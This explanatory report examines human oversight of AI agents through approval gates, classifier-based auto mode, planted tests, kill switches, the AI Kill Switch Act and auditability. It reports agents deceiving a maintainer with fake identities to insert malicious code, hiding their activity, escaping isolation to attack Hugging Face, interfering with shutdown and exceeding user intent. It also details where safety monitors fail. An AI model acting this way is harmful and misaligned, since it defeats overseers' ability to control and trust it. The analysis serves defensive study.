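*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

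Frequent interruptions are not necessarily well timed. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons. An interruption can also come too late to stop a payment.

### A reviewer who said no

People sometimes catch an agent's bad action even when the agent is trying to deceive them. In AISI's July 2026 cybersecurity test, agents went beyond their task. In the most serious sequence, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI's investigation has found no resulting real-world harm.

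Human review worked here partly because the maintainer knew the code and was judging a stranger's contribution, which open-source maintainers have good reason to distrust. A manager who approves requests from the firm's own agent all day has less reason to be suspicious. The maintainer also controlled whether the change went in, so rejecting it was enough to stop it.

One refusal is not enough to estimate how often reviewers catch bad actions. AISI lists human review among the factors that limited the damage, but adds that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, because no technical barrier was in place that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

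### Putting a classifier in the approver's place

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by no longer asking users to approve most actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (here, a language model instructed to sort actions into safe and unsafe) makes most of the decisions a human approver would otherwise make. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in this mode by November 2026. As Anthropic first described it, an action goes through the following checks.

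1. Claude Code lets through tools that cannot change anything, such as a file search, and edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo later.
2. A fast filter examines every other action and answers only yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the filter flags the action, the classifier looks again and reasons step by step before deciding.
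4. If it still blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to decide.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removed the output because prompt injections usually arrive there. The payments rule puts the agent's explanation last on the approver's screen to guard against the same kind of persuasion.

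Anthropic measured two kinds of error, harmless actions that the classifier blocked and dangerous ones that it let through.

| Test set | Error | After the fast filter | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

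The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but increases misses. The 17% figure is closest to real accidents, but it represents only about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history.

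Anthropic also gave the classifier the same dangerous commands that its 1,053 testers had faced. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it let through, so adding them to the classifier would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The comparison warrants caution because Anthropic ran it, chose the commands and sells the product. Anthropic also reports that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. But users pick their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behavior, but points out that auto mode still misses 11% of the dangerous commands.

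For an agent that runs hundreds of commands a day, the comparison favors the classifier over an inattentive person, but it doesn't justify removing the manager's approval from a $10,000 payment. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for users who review every action carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An approver can also know things that don't appear in any message or tool call, such as what the supplier said on the phone that morning.

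### Limits set in advance

Making more decisions in advance, as the payments rule does with its allow and deny rules, would also reduce reliance on tired approvers. Anthropic's researchers take a similar view in their study of experienced users. They argue that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should ask whether people can monitor and intervene.

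Yan's experiment directly tested whether ordinary users can set such limits. Before the simulated day began, one group of 35 people set four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. This group blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, roughly 20 percentage points less than the group that had to approve everything.

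This was mostly because they had not set limits. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which meant they had to make those decisions themselves later in the day, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. "Allow" rules automatically approved only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. For private information, "never" would have stopped every unrequested action without blocking anything the task needed, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask".

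It is unclear why this group approved so much more readily than people who faced every request. "Never" rules had already removed some actions from the requests this group saw, but that cannot explain the whole gap, since the group also let more through when Yan counted all the actions together. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already taken precautions. Yan added some participants to this group later without random assignment, but the result was similar among those recruited at the start.

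The experiment is evidence against asking users to write broad rules for cases they have not seen, but it is little evidence against limits in general. The few "never" rules that people wrote worked as written, automatically stopping 31 unrequested actions, though they also stopped 11 that the task required. A finance department is better placed than Yan's volunteers to avoid these problems because it can base its limits on past payments and make them specific, for example by requiring that an account number has not changed for 30 days. A person will still review whatever falls outside the limits, so it is worth improving that person's chances of catching bad actions.

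### Making approval work better

The easiest improvement is to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) argues that once reviewers tire, a system that sends them more actions can be less safe than one that sends fewer. Anthropic's catch rates can be used to illustrate this. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day and, over ten days, the riskiest 20 each day include 20 bad actions in total, while the other 80 include two. An approver who sees everything catches 17% of the bad actions in the first half of each day and 5% in the second, or about 2.4 of the 22. An approver who sees only the riskiest 20 each day stays at 17% and catches 3.4, despite never seeing two of the bad actions.

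Catching 3.4 out of 22 is still poor, so the requests also have to make people check carefully. In the silent-defect study, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. The extra time probably reflects real checking, but a forced delay might only make people wait. Many of those who missed a defect had done some generic checking that would have looked the same whether the code was right or wrong.

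One remedy, suggested by Mitchell and colleagues, is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. For a payment to a changed account, the gate could require the manager to call the supplier on a number already on file and type in the account number the supplier gives. The gate would then compare it with the one in the payment instruction, and a fraudulent account number would produce a mismatch. The manager can't complete this step without paying attention. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend a written justification in the operator's own words for high-stakes decisions. That is easier to add to any screen, but a busy manager may soon type "checked, fine" every time. Both papers rely on earlier research on how people use AI advice, and neither tests these steps on people approving an agent's actions.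 Some early evidence also suggests that users dislike systems that make them think harder.

The decline during Anthropic's sessions is a reason to try rotation and breaks, which address fatigue. But they can do little more than restore a fresh approver's performance, and the fresh testers caught only about 17% of the bad actions.

If two approvers each catch 13.6% of bad requests and their misses are unrelated, together they catch about 25%. But their misses are usually related, because some bad actions are hard for everyone to catch. In the silent-defect study, the catch rate ranged from 75% on one task to 8% on another. Suppose half of a firm's bad payments are as easy to catch as the defects in the first task and half are as hard as those in the second. One reviewer would catch 41.5% of them. Two reviewers would catch about 66% if their misses were unrelated, but only about 55% if they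 struggled with the same hard cases. Each may also look less carefully because the other is there. Giving them different jobs helps, with one confirming the bank details and the other confirming that the goods arrived.

The results by Python skill suggest that the approver should be someone who could have done the work, and Mitchell and colleagues add that this person should not benefit from the approval. For example, a sales manager whose bonus depends on a shipment is a bad choice to approve the payment that releases it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that organizations create an illusion of control when they give people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do it. A manager who has to clear 300 requests by five o'clock, for instance, doesn't have time to check them properly.

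### Planted tests

Planted tests can show a firm whether any of this works. Airport security has a well-established version called threat image projection, in which software adds the image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds or lets the bag pass, the system reveals that the threat was artificial and records the result. Screeners practice spotting threats they may never see in a real bag, and their managers learn how often screeners miss the planted ones.

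An approval gate can work the same way. For example, it shows the finance manager a request to pay $4,300 into a supplier's new account. The attached letter about the change comes from a slightly misspelled address. The request is fake, so no money moves if the manager approves it. The gate then reveals the test and points out the address. Anthropic's experiment gave each person one planted test of this kind.

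Feedback may itself help reviewers catch more bad actions. Programmers in the silent-defect study caught 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their solutions had really performed. Practice may account for some of the improvement, since nobody did the second round without the feedback. Another result suggests that alertness fades quickly. Programmers caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a trouble-free task came in between. With so few cases, the size of the drop is very uncertain, but if it is real, occasionally planting a bad action won't keep reviewers alert for a week.

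To turn the results into a claim about an approver, suppose that the approver misses a share m of bad requests, and that each planted request is a separate trial. The chance of catching all n of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a perfect score is good evidence that the miss rate is lower than m. The boundary is where

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When m is small, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so

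m ≈ 3/n.

If an approver catches 60 out of 60 bad actions, we can therefore be 95% confident that their miss rate is below 5%. The table uses the exact formula because 3/n is slightly too high when n is small.

| Planted requests, all caught | Miss rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If approvers catch 59 of 60 planted bad actions, the result supports only the claim that their miss rate is below about 7.7%. Supporting a 5% limit with one miss takes 93 planted actions. The firm has to fix the number beforehand, because otherwise it could keep testing until the record looked good and then stop.

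Sixty planted bad actions are also a lot for one person, because at one per working day they take about three months, during which the approver may improve or get bored. A firm could give six managers ten each, but the result would then describe the group's average. For any one manager, catching all ten rules out only a miss rate above 26%.

An approver who rejects everything would get a perfect score, so the firm should also track how many harmless requests each manager turns down. Yan similarly checked that participants let through the actions the task required. The firm should be careful how it uses the scores. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start working to improve the measure. They suggest responding to a missed planted request with a break, a rotation or more training. Managers who lose bonuses for missing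 planted requests will have good reason to warn each other about them.

### When a planted request is unlike a real one

The 3/n rule applies only to bad requests that resemble the planted ones. Suppose the planted payments resemble half of the bad payments a firm faces, and nobody thought to plant the kinds that make up the other half. If the manager catches all 60 planted payments, the rule shows that the manager misses fewer than 5% of the first half. But if the manager misses all of the second half, the overall miss rate is about 50%, and the tests would not detect it.

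It is hard to make planted bad actions resemble real ones, because the person who invents them usually gives them a flaw that a reviewer could find. The commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous. Real misbehavior in Anthropic's incident log tends to look like sensible problem-solving that goes a step further than the user wanted, such as using a password the agent happened to find. Nothing in such a request looks wrong by itself, so the approver has to remember what the user asked for and notice that this was not part of it.

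Basing planted actions on real incidents helps, but the known incidents are not typical either. The 52 real cases in Anthropic's test set came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes actions that nobody noticed, which are the ones an approver is most likely to miss. A fixed planted action also doesn't adapt when someone challenges it, whereas the agent in the AISI incident edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

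A firm can narrow the gap by having someone other than the approvers' own manager write the planted payments, varying how hard they are to catch, and reporting the catch rate for each type. It should also thoroughly check a random sample of approved payments every month, calling the supplier if necessary. Any bad payment found this way is one that a manager actually approved, so with the names and amounts changed, it makes a better test than an invented one.

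## How do sign-off stops compare with kill switches and human overrides?

If a manager approves a bad payment, someone watching the agent may still be able to limit the damage by using an override to correct the agent's next payment or a kill switch to shut the agent down. A firm could also rely on these two controls instead of approvals, since they let the agent work without interruption.

| | Sign-off stop | Override | Kill switch |
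|---|---|---|---|
| When the person acts | Before the action | During the action, or soon enough afterwards to reverse it | Usually after the first harm, to prevent more |
| If nobody responds | The action does not happen | The action goes ahead | The system keeps running |
| Who has to notice the problem | Software detects that the action needs approval; the approver has to see that it is wrong | The person watching | Someone with access to the switch |
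| How much stops | One action and the steps that depend on it | One decision or task | The whole system, including its harmless work |
| What is left behind | A saved run that can continue after the decision | A running system with a corrected decision | Possibly half-finished work, and instructions already on their way |
| Human time | One decision per request | Constant attention while the system runs | Very little until an emergency, then repairs |

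A fail-closed sign-off stop, like a two-key missile launch, blocks action until people approve it, so nobody needs to keep watch. Overrides and kill switches normally let the system continue unless someone intervenes, so an absent operator in effect permits everything. Designers can reverse this default. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people halt dangerous systems, Perez (2026) describes chemical plants in which a loss of power or signal moves the process toward a safe state. An agent's credentials could similarly expire every hour unless an operator renewed them, though this would add little protection if the operator did so out of habit.

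People can also fail to use a stop right beside them. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Boston-area subway station and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes. Training does not guarantee action either. Pilots are supposed to break off an unstable landing approach and go around, but according to research that Perez cites, they do so only about 3% of the time.

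Perez also studied 1,213 recorded incidents of harm from AI systems. Two language models classified the reports, and Perez settled many of the harder disagreements. Nothing interrupted the system in 972 of the incidents (80%), including 340 in which a stop was available but nobody used it. Of the 241 stops that did occur, 209 came from companies, regulators, courts and service providers, and only 32 came from a technical control acting in real time. The database probably misses many cases in which a switch prevented any harm, so these figures cannot show how often kill switches succeed. But they are a reason to doubt that somebody will use a switch in time just because it exists.

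A kill switch can also stop far more than intended. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 did not return worldwide until July 1. An approval gate, by contrast, can hold a single payment while letting others through.

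Like an approval, a stop order must come from someone authorized to give it. In one case Perez recounts, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Some models have also interfered with shutdown in tests, so a kill switch should act on something the model cannot control, such as its credentials or network connection.

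### Forty payments to the wrong account

Suppose an agent has to make 40 payments of £500 but has the wrong account number. It makes one payment every five seconds, or £100 a second, and would finish in 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

An operator who notices after three minutes and uses the kill switch stops the agent after 36 payments, when £18,000 has already gone to the wrong account and only £2,000 is left to save. The operator also has to check whether the agent sent a 37th payment just before it shut down, and restart whatever else it was doing.

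An override at the same moment leaves the same £18,000 in the wrong account. But the operator can correct the account number, so the last four payments go to the right place and the agent's other tasks continue.

A sign-off rule holds every payment, including the first, until a manager decides on it. At 30 seconds each, the 40 decisions take 20 minutes, six times as long as the agent needed to make the payments.

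The manager can avoid most of this work by approving the payments as one batch. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this kind of grouping, such as an agent presenting five file writes together. A single request would show the account, the 40 amounts and the £20,000 total. It might also make the error easier to see, because 40 identical payments to one account look stranger in a list than one at a time. The approval should cover only the listed payments, so that the agent cannot add a 41st.

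A batch also makes everything depend on one decision. If the manager catches a bad request with probability d, the average loss is (1 − d) × £20,000. An operator who notices after t seconds lets through about £100 × t. The two losses are equal when

t = 200 × (1 − d).

If the manager catches 70% of bad requests, the average loss is £6,000, and the operator would have to notice within a minute to do as well. If the manager catches only 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the average loss is £17,280, which is only slightly less than the loss when the operator took three minutes.

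The comparison depends on how often the agent makes payments and how large they are. If it made one £500 payment an hour, a three-minute delay in overriding it would cost the firm at most one payment. But an override three minutes after a single £20,000 payment would not recover the money unless the bank could reverse the transfer.

A weekly limit like the one in the payments rule can work better than any of these with much less human effort. Suppose the wrong account belongs to another approved supplier and the limit is £2,000. The first four payments go through, but 25 seconds into the run the gate holds the fifth for a manager to review. If the manager sees the error, the firm has lost £2,000 and the manager has made one decision.

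### How machines stop

Halting a machine can itself be dangerous, so engineers have had to distinguish between kinds of stop. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, summarizes the three stop categories defined in IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. The last column of the table applies these categories to the payments agent.

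| Category | What the machine does | A similar stop for the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once and comes to rest without control | The operator kills the program, even in the middle of a payment |
| 1 | Stops under control, then loses power | The harness waits for the bank's answer to the current payment and records it, then revokes the agent's access |
| 2 | Stops under control and keeps its power | The agent finishes its current step and pauses, with its state saved and its access intact |

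The standard generally requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment. It allows exceptions for machines where keeping the power on prevents further hazards, provided that something monitors whether the machine stays still.

Cutting the power is not always the safest way to stop a robot. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a walking robot that would fall over if it lost power mid-step, so its designers chose a controlled stop that keeps the power on while the robot comes to a standstill.

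Chemical plants have a similar problem on a larger scale. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Halting it abruptly could cause an explosion or a toxic release, so operators have to shut the plant down in a fixed order. Perez also describes the rules California adopted after a 2012 fire at a Chevron refinery. Any refinery employee may recommend a shutdown because of a hazard, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

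If halting a system midway is unsafe, its designers need to choose a better place to stop. SAE J3016, a standard for automated driving, calls this the minimal risk condition. *ARC-2* (2026), a paper on keeping AI systems compliant, explains that this condition accounts for both the risk of continuing and the risk of stopping. A self-driving car with a failing sensor should not continue to its destination, but stopping in the fast lane may be worse than driving slowly to the shoulder.

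Software can need a minimal risk state too. Suppose an agent is moving customer records from one database to another, deleting each old record after copying it. A category 0 stop between those two steps leaves a harmless duplicate. If the agent deletes each record before copying it, the same stop could lose the record. The developer can choose the safer order and let the agent finish the current record before it stops.

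This also affects where a sign-off stop should go. Suppose an agent has to cancel a traveler's flight and book another, and needs approval only for the new booking. If the manager rejects the booking or doesn't answer, the fail-closed rule works as written but leaves the traveler without a flight. The stop should instead come before the cancellation and show the manager both steps, so that rejecting them leaves the original booking in place.

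ISO 13850, the machine safety standard for emergency stops, forbids using an emergency stop as a substitute for other safeguards. A factory cannot leave the guard off a saw just because the saw has an emergency stop. By the same reasoning, a firm shouldn't give an AI agent unrestricted access to its bank account just because someone can switch the agent off.

### Knight Capital

The US stock trading firm Knight Capital is a well-known example of people failing to stop an automated system in time. On August 1, 2012, it began using new software to route its orders to exchanges. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a technician had not copied the new code to one of the firm's eight servers. On that server, orders that should have triggered a new function instead triggered an old, defective one, which kept sending orders to the market after the original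 orders had been filled.

While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but they were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight's staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused those servers to run the old function as well. An override relies on the person understanding what has gone wrong, and the staff had minutes to diagnose a fault they had never seen. Cutting the system's connection to the exchanges would have required much less understanding, but would still have left Knight holding billions of dollars' worth of stock it had never meant to buy.

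Market rules now combine limits on orders with kill switches. A US rule already in force in 2012 requires brokers to have controls that stop orders from reaching the exchange if they would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls under this rule. Since January 2018, the European Union has also required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", which must be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately but cannot undo completed trades.

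A person could not approve millions of trades in 45 minutes, so sign-off for each order would not have helped Knight. As with the fifth £500 payment, a limit on the total could have stopped the system automatically, in this case a limit on the firm's position, and a person could then have decided whether to let it continue.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require the largest AI companies to have a kill switch. The announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), gives two recent events as reasons for the bill. The government used an export-control order to take Anthropic's two models offline, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

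The attack began during an internal test of the agents' hacking skills. As Perez recounts, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI, which had the power to shut the agents down, traced the attack to its own agents four days later.

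The duty in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others, for example as an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems that a company operates or offers only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

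Each covered company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The sponsors' announcement also lists throttling, or slowing the system down. In the bill itself, throttling is one of several milder measures that the department must consider requiring, along with disabling a single capability and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

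Four kinds of incident could lead to a government order:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without authorization

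None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior in a controlled setting) or other structured testing. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it.

Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a stop, but would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. Lieu, arguing for the bill in August 2026, described a shutdown as a last resort after lesser restrictions. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify affected users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would verify this by audit, inspection or other means.

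A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail and the stop would continue, as it does when no one responds at a fail-closed gate. The company could also seek review by a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

Reports give different figures for the fines because the bill sets two levels. A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for violating the act, for example by not keeping the ability to shut its system down, and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, for example by defying an order. Huxiu's *AI Kill Switch 法案* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business news site, gives the lower figure in its summary and the higher one in the article.

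The bill is not law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, the bill will expire and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". In September 2026, the US Senate blocked a similar proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act from Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

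### Would the act stop a dangerous agent in time?

The Huxiu analysis argues that if the government has to wait for ten deaths or $100 million in losses, a kill switch can only help manage a disaster. But acting on every anomaly may cut off a hospital or bank for no good reason.

This objection is weaker against the bill's text than against most summaries of it, because only one of the four triggers requires deaths or losses. An attempt to disable a monitor could be enough. But the Secretary must still find that an incident has occurred, so the emergency power doesn't cover a danger that is only likely. The fourth trigger, pursuing an unintended goal, is too broad. An agent that deletes the wrong mailbox could arguably meet it, which leaves a great deal to the Secretary's judgment.

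A second objection is that shutting down a model does not recall the instructions it has already sent. The Huxiu analysis separates three tasks: stopping the model from generating new plans, blocking access to it, and preventing earlier instructions from taking effect. The abilities the bill expressly requires cover the first two. If the payments agent sent the bank all 40 payments as scheduled transfers in a single file, shutting down the model one second later would stop none of them, and somebody would have to cancel them at the bank.

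I think this is the more serious objection for agents, because it applies no matter how early the order comes. Khan found that even inside the company's own software, cancelling a run may leave a tool running. A sign-off stop avoids the problem by holding the instruction before it is sent.

The exemption for testing is also awkward, since the attack on Hugging Face began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion article, objects that the bill excludes the incidents that prompted it. The wording leaves some doubt, because an attack on another company's live systems is arguably no longer part of a structured test. But the bill covers systems that a company offers to others, so an unreleased model would probably fall outside it anyway. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI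 models* (2026) adds that the government would still depend on the companies' cooperation.

CyberScoop's main argument is that a mandatory kill switch would create a new weakness for attackers to exploit. The article compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found a serious flaw a year later. It acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the chip exposed private messages, whereas a kill switch would make a service unavailable. AI companies can already take models offline if they run them on servers they control, as Anthropic did in June, so the law would often preserve an existing ability.

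Attackers do target shutdown systems, though. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. Perez notes that they discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. If power grids and banks come to depend on one AI model, its off switch will need at least as much protection as the model. The bill does tell the department to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

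Giella quotes Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, as saying that AI systems have not reached the point where they "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". Gates would rather see mandatory monitoring. But Manheim and Homewood point out that monitoring helps only if someone can act on what it detects. The attack on Hugging Face also shows that agents that can be shut down can still do damage before anyone identifies them.

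### Choosing and combining the three

A sign-off stop works best for separate actions that are high-stakes, hard to reverse and rare enough for a person to examine, such as a large payment to a new account or the deletion of a production database. The approver can take an hour to decide without making anything worse, as long as the gate holds all the related parts of the action.

An override is better than a sign-off stop for continuous work that a person can follow and correct, such as steering a vehicle or directing a robot arm. A person can't approve every small movement of a steering wheel, and pausing one to wait for approval could cause a crash. But the system has to be slow enough, and its mistakes visible enough, for the person to respond, so an override offers little protection against an agent that makes a payment every five seconds while its operator is doing something else.

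A kill switch is for failures that nobody planned for, including a failure of the gate itself. If an attacker has stolen the gate's bank credential, approval rules can't stop them, and the firm needs to revoke that credential at once. A kill switch can also help when nobody understands the fault, as at Knight, because the operator only has to recognize that something is badly wrong.

Most serious systems need more than one of these because they fail for different reasons. An approver can miss a bad request, an operator can look away, and a kill switch can stop the system too late. Process plants use the same approach. An operator first responds to an alarm. If that fails, an automatic shutdown follows, and if the shutdown also fails, relief valves and physical containment limit the damage.

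*ARC-2* applies a similar sequence to AI-controlled machines. The machine first brings its current action to a safe intermediate point, for example by setting down a load or returning a patient to a supported position. It then sends a qualified operator a request to take over, with its current state and the reason for the request. If the handover doesn't happen within a set time, the machine makes a controlled stop. A breach of a basic safety limit may require cutting the power immediately, even mid-action.

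For the payments agent, the approval gate and its limits should be the main safeguard. A manager should also be able to correct or cancel a running task. The kill switch should be separate from both the agent and the gate, so that one fault or stolen password cannot disable all of them. When someone uses it, it should revoke the bank credential, reject every payment still waiting for approval, and produce a list of recent and scheduled payments. A person can then call the bank and try to stop any that have already gone out.

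## How can an outsider check that approvals really happened?

Customers of a firm that uses an AI agent rarely see its approval gate. They see a promise in a contract or brochure, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues use this sentence as their main example because an auditor could have every log the firm keeps and still not know whether the promise is true.

One problem is the loose wording. "Approves" could mean clicking a button in the agent's chat window, or signing in to a separate system and confirming a particular attachment. The sentence gives no dates, so the firm could answer any counterexample by saying that the rule took effect a week later. It also doesn't specify which records count as evidence, so two auditors could examine the same email, accept different proof of approval, and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

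### A claim that an auditor can check

Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable if it fixes four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes each one, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. The idea comes from professional auditing, where auditors check that the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before they accept a job. Fixing the claim in advance also stops a firm from narrowing it after unfavorable evidence turns up.

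The middle column of the table gives their version of the email claim. The last column gives a claim in the same form for the payments agent from the earlier sections.

| | Email claim | Payments claim |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | Policy P-7, version 3: before the email goes out, a signed-in person must approve a grant that names its recipient and attachment. | The payments rule, version 1. |
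| Actions and period | Every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. | Every payment that the agent started from the firm's accounts in March 2026. |
| Records and writers | Agent log (the agent); grant log (the authorization server, which issues permissions); delivery log (the mail gateway). | Statement (the bank); grant log (the authorization server); invoices, purchase orders and the dated history of the supplier list (the finance system). |
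| Decision rule | One proven violation contradicts the claim. Support requires proof that every email conformed. | The same, for payments. |

The rewritten email claim is much narrower than the promise. It leaves out emails without attachments and accepts one approval for a batch of documents, so a customer worried about confidential text in the body of a message would learn nothing from the verdict. The payments claim differs from its slogan even more. "A person approves every payment" would be false even at a firm that followed its rule perfectly, because the rule lets the firm pay small bills from familiar suppliers without review.

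There are three possible verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records prove that at least one covered action broke the policy. If the violation is an absence, such as a missing grant, the log that should hold the grant must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** the records prove that they capture every covered action and that each one conformed.
- **Undecidable:** the records prove neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

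### The email case

Zhao and colleagues apply these verdicts to a fictional firm whose agent summarizes documents and emails them. They constructed the records for teaching and ran no agent, so the case explains the method but isn't evidence of how real firms behave. The gateway computes a hash of every attachment it delivers, so the auditor can check that the file that left the firm is the one somebody approved.

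| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's settings, which include an approval step and let it email any domain. | Undecidable for March, because settings do not record which emails went out. |
| B | Email tx-19. The server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway recorded the delivery at 10:02:15. The recipient and attachment match in all three logs. | This email met the policy. |
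| C | Email tx-23, to a press address. The agent logged a confirmation in its chat window and the gateway logged the delivery. The server's log is complete and holds no grant for the email. | This email broke the policy, which contradicts the claim for March. |
| D | Email tx-31. The agent's entry names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. | Undecidable for this email. |
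| E | The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails. The gateway delivered four from the agent's account, and the server holds no grant for the fourth. | Undecidable for the fourth email. |

In State C, one email without a grant is enough to disprove the claim, because the claim covers every email. Somebody using the account "alvarez" apparently confirmed the email in the chat window, but no approval of it reached the authorization server. Alvarez may well have meant to send it, but the confirmation doesn't count as a grant because only the agent's own software recorded it.

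Under AIMS, a draft internet standard, confirmations in an agent's interface likewise "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and software must tie them to a grant from the authorization server. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) had proposed ways to apply existing login and permission standards to agents. Its six authors work for companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, adopted the proposal and replaced it with AIMS.

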